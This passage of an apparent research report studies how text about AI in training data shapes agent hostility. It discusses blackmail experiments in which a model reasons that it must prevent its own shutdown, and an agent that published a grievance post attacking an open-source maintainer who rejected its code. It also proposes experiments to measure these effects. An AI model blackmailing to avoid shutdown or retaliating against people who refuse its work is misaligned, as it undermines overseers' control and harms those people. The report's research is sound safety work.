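These results come from one artificial game, mostly with a single training run per condition, but they fit Kutasov and colleagues' idea of a gap quite well. Text about how AI systems behave seems to matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover, and to lose its influence quickly in those it does. This may also explain why the effects of Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning while those in OpenAI's experiment mostly faded. Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction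 as its documents, whereas OpenAI's was about mathematics and code, so there was no reason to expect it to preserve the effects.

A small number of examples could therefore affect an agent's hostility more than a large genre does. For instance, a few hundred post-training records in which an agent argues with a reviewer and gets its way might increase hostility more than every story about HAL 9000 in the corpus. That increase might be reversed by a few hundred records in which the agent accepts the reviewer's refusal and moves on.

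### From blackmail to grievance

Blackmail only partly matches the behavior traced in this report. It counts as a threat in the scoring guide for the simulated rejection, but it need not involve a grievance. Kutasov and colleagues print one model's reasoning: its goal is to serve American interests, a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and it must therefore prevent the shutdown. The reasoning includes no complaint that Johnson has treated the model unfairly. The matplotlib agent, by contrast, had a grievance but made no known threat.

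The two could easily have different sources. Machines that fight for survival are common in fiction about AI, and callout posts about gatekeeping are common on forums. The agent's complaint of prejudice against AI might draw on both, since some fiction presents machines as a mistreated minority. Tice and colleagues list their study's topics as deception, power-seeking, flattery, hidden underperformance and the protection of an AI's own goals, and neither their scenario documents nor their questions focus on prejudice against AI.

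In a side experiment that comes closer to testing hostility, Tice and colleagues gave the base models a personality questionnaire. One question asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business "as a form of payback", and the possible answers include spreading rumors and talking over the grievance. Removing text about AI had made bad choices less common in stories about AI, but on this questionnaire the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on psychopathy and the other two hostile traits. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model answered more randomly because it understood too little about how an AI should respond.

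Adding good examples lowered the scores for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people, though post-training removed most of this effect. The good examples hardly affected a second set of traits, including agreeableness. This suggests that documents about AI and high-stakes decisions have a fairly narrow influence, and that a model could learn from them not to deceive its developers without becoming more pleasant to maintainers.

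A grievance also depends on what the agent believes about the other person. MJ Rathbun's post centered on a guess about motive, that Shambaugh felt threatened. *Social Priors* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about the people who use AI. This training changed how much the models trusted people and what intentions they attributed to them. Documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern. If an agent's suspicion of a maintainer comes from pretraining, text about how people treat machines could matter more than text about how machines treat people. None of the blackmail experiments varied the text about how people treat machines.

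The idea of a gap in safety training applies best here, because an agent with a blog and a list of scheduled reminders, whose code has just been refused, is in a very different situation from an assistant chatting with a user. The name test is also relevant. MJ Rathbun had its own name and a file describing its identity, so any good conduct that the model's developer had attached to the assistant's usual name may have had less influence. This is easy to check by running the simulated rejection twice with the same personality file, once under the assistant's own name and once under an invented one. If hostility rises with the invented name, safety training has become attached to a character that most OpenClaw users replace on the first day.

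Anthropic's remedy might also reduce hostility after a rejected pull request, whatever the cause of that hostility. Stories about an AI that takes criticism calmly resemble that situation more than they resemble blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues measured the stories' effect on blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, and on a broader automated assessment, but report no test in which someone turns down the model's work.

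The experiment on issue threads and forum arguments could add text about AI as a third genre, replacing hostile portrayals of AI systems with neutral descriptions. Researchers would then test each trained agent on both the blackmail scenario and the rejected contribution, sometimes with a prompt that describes it as a human employee or programmer. If removing the hostile portrayals reduced blackmail only when the prompt did not describe the agent as human, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's account. If the attacks on maintainers stayed just as common, they would need a different explanation.
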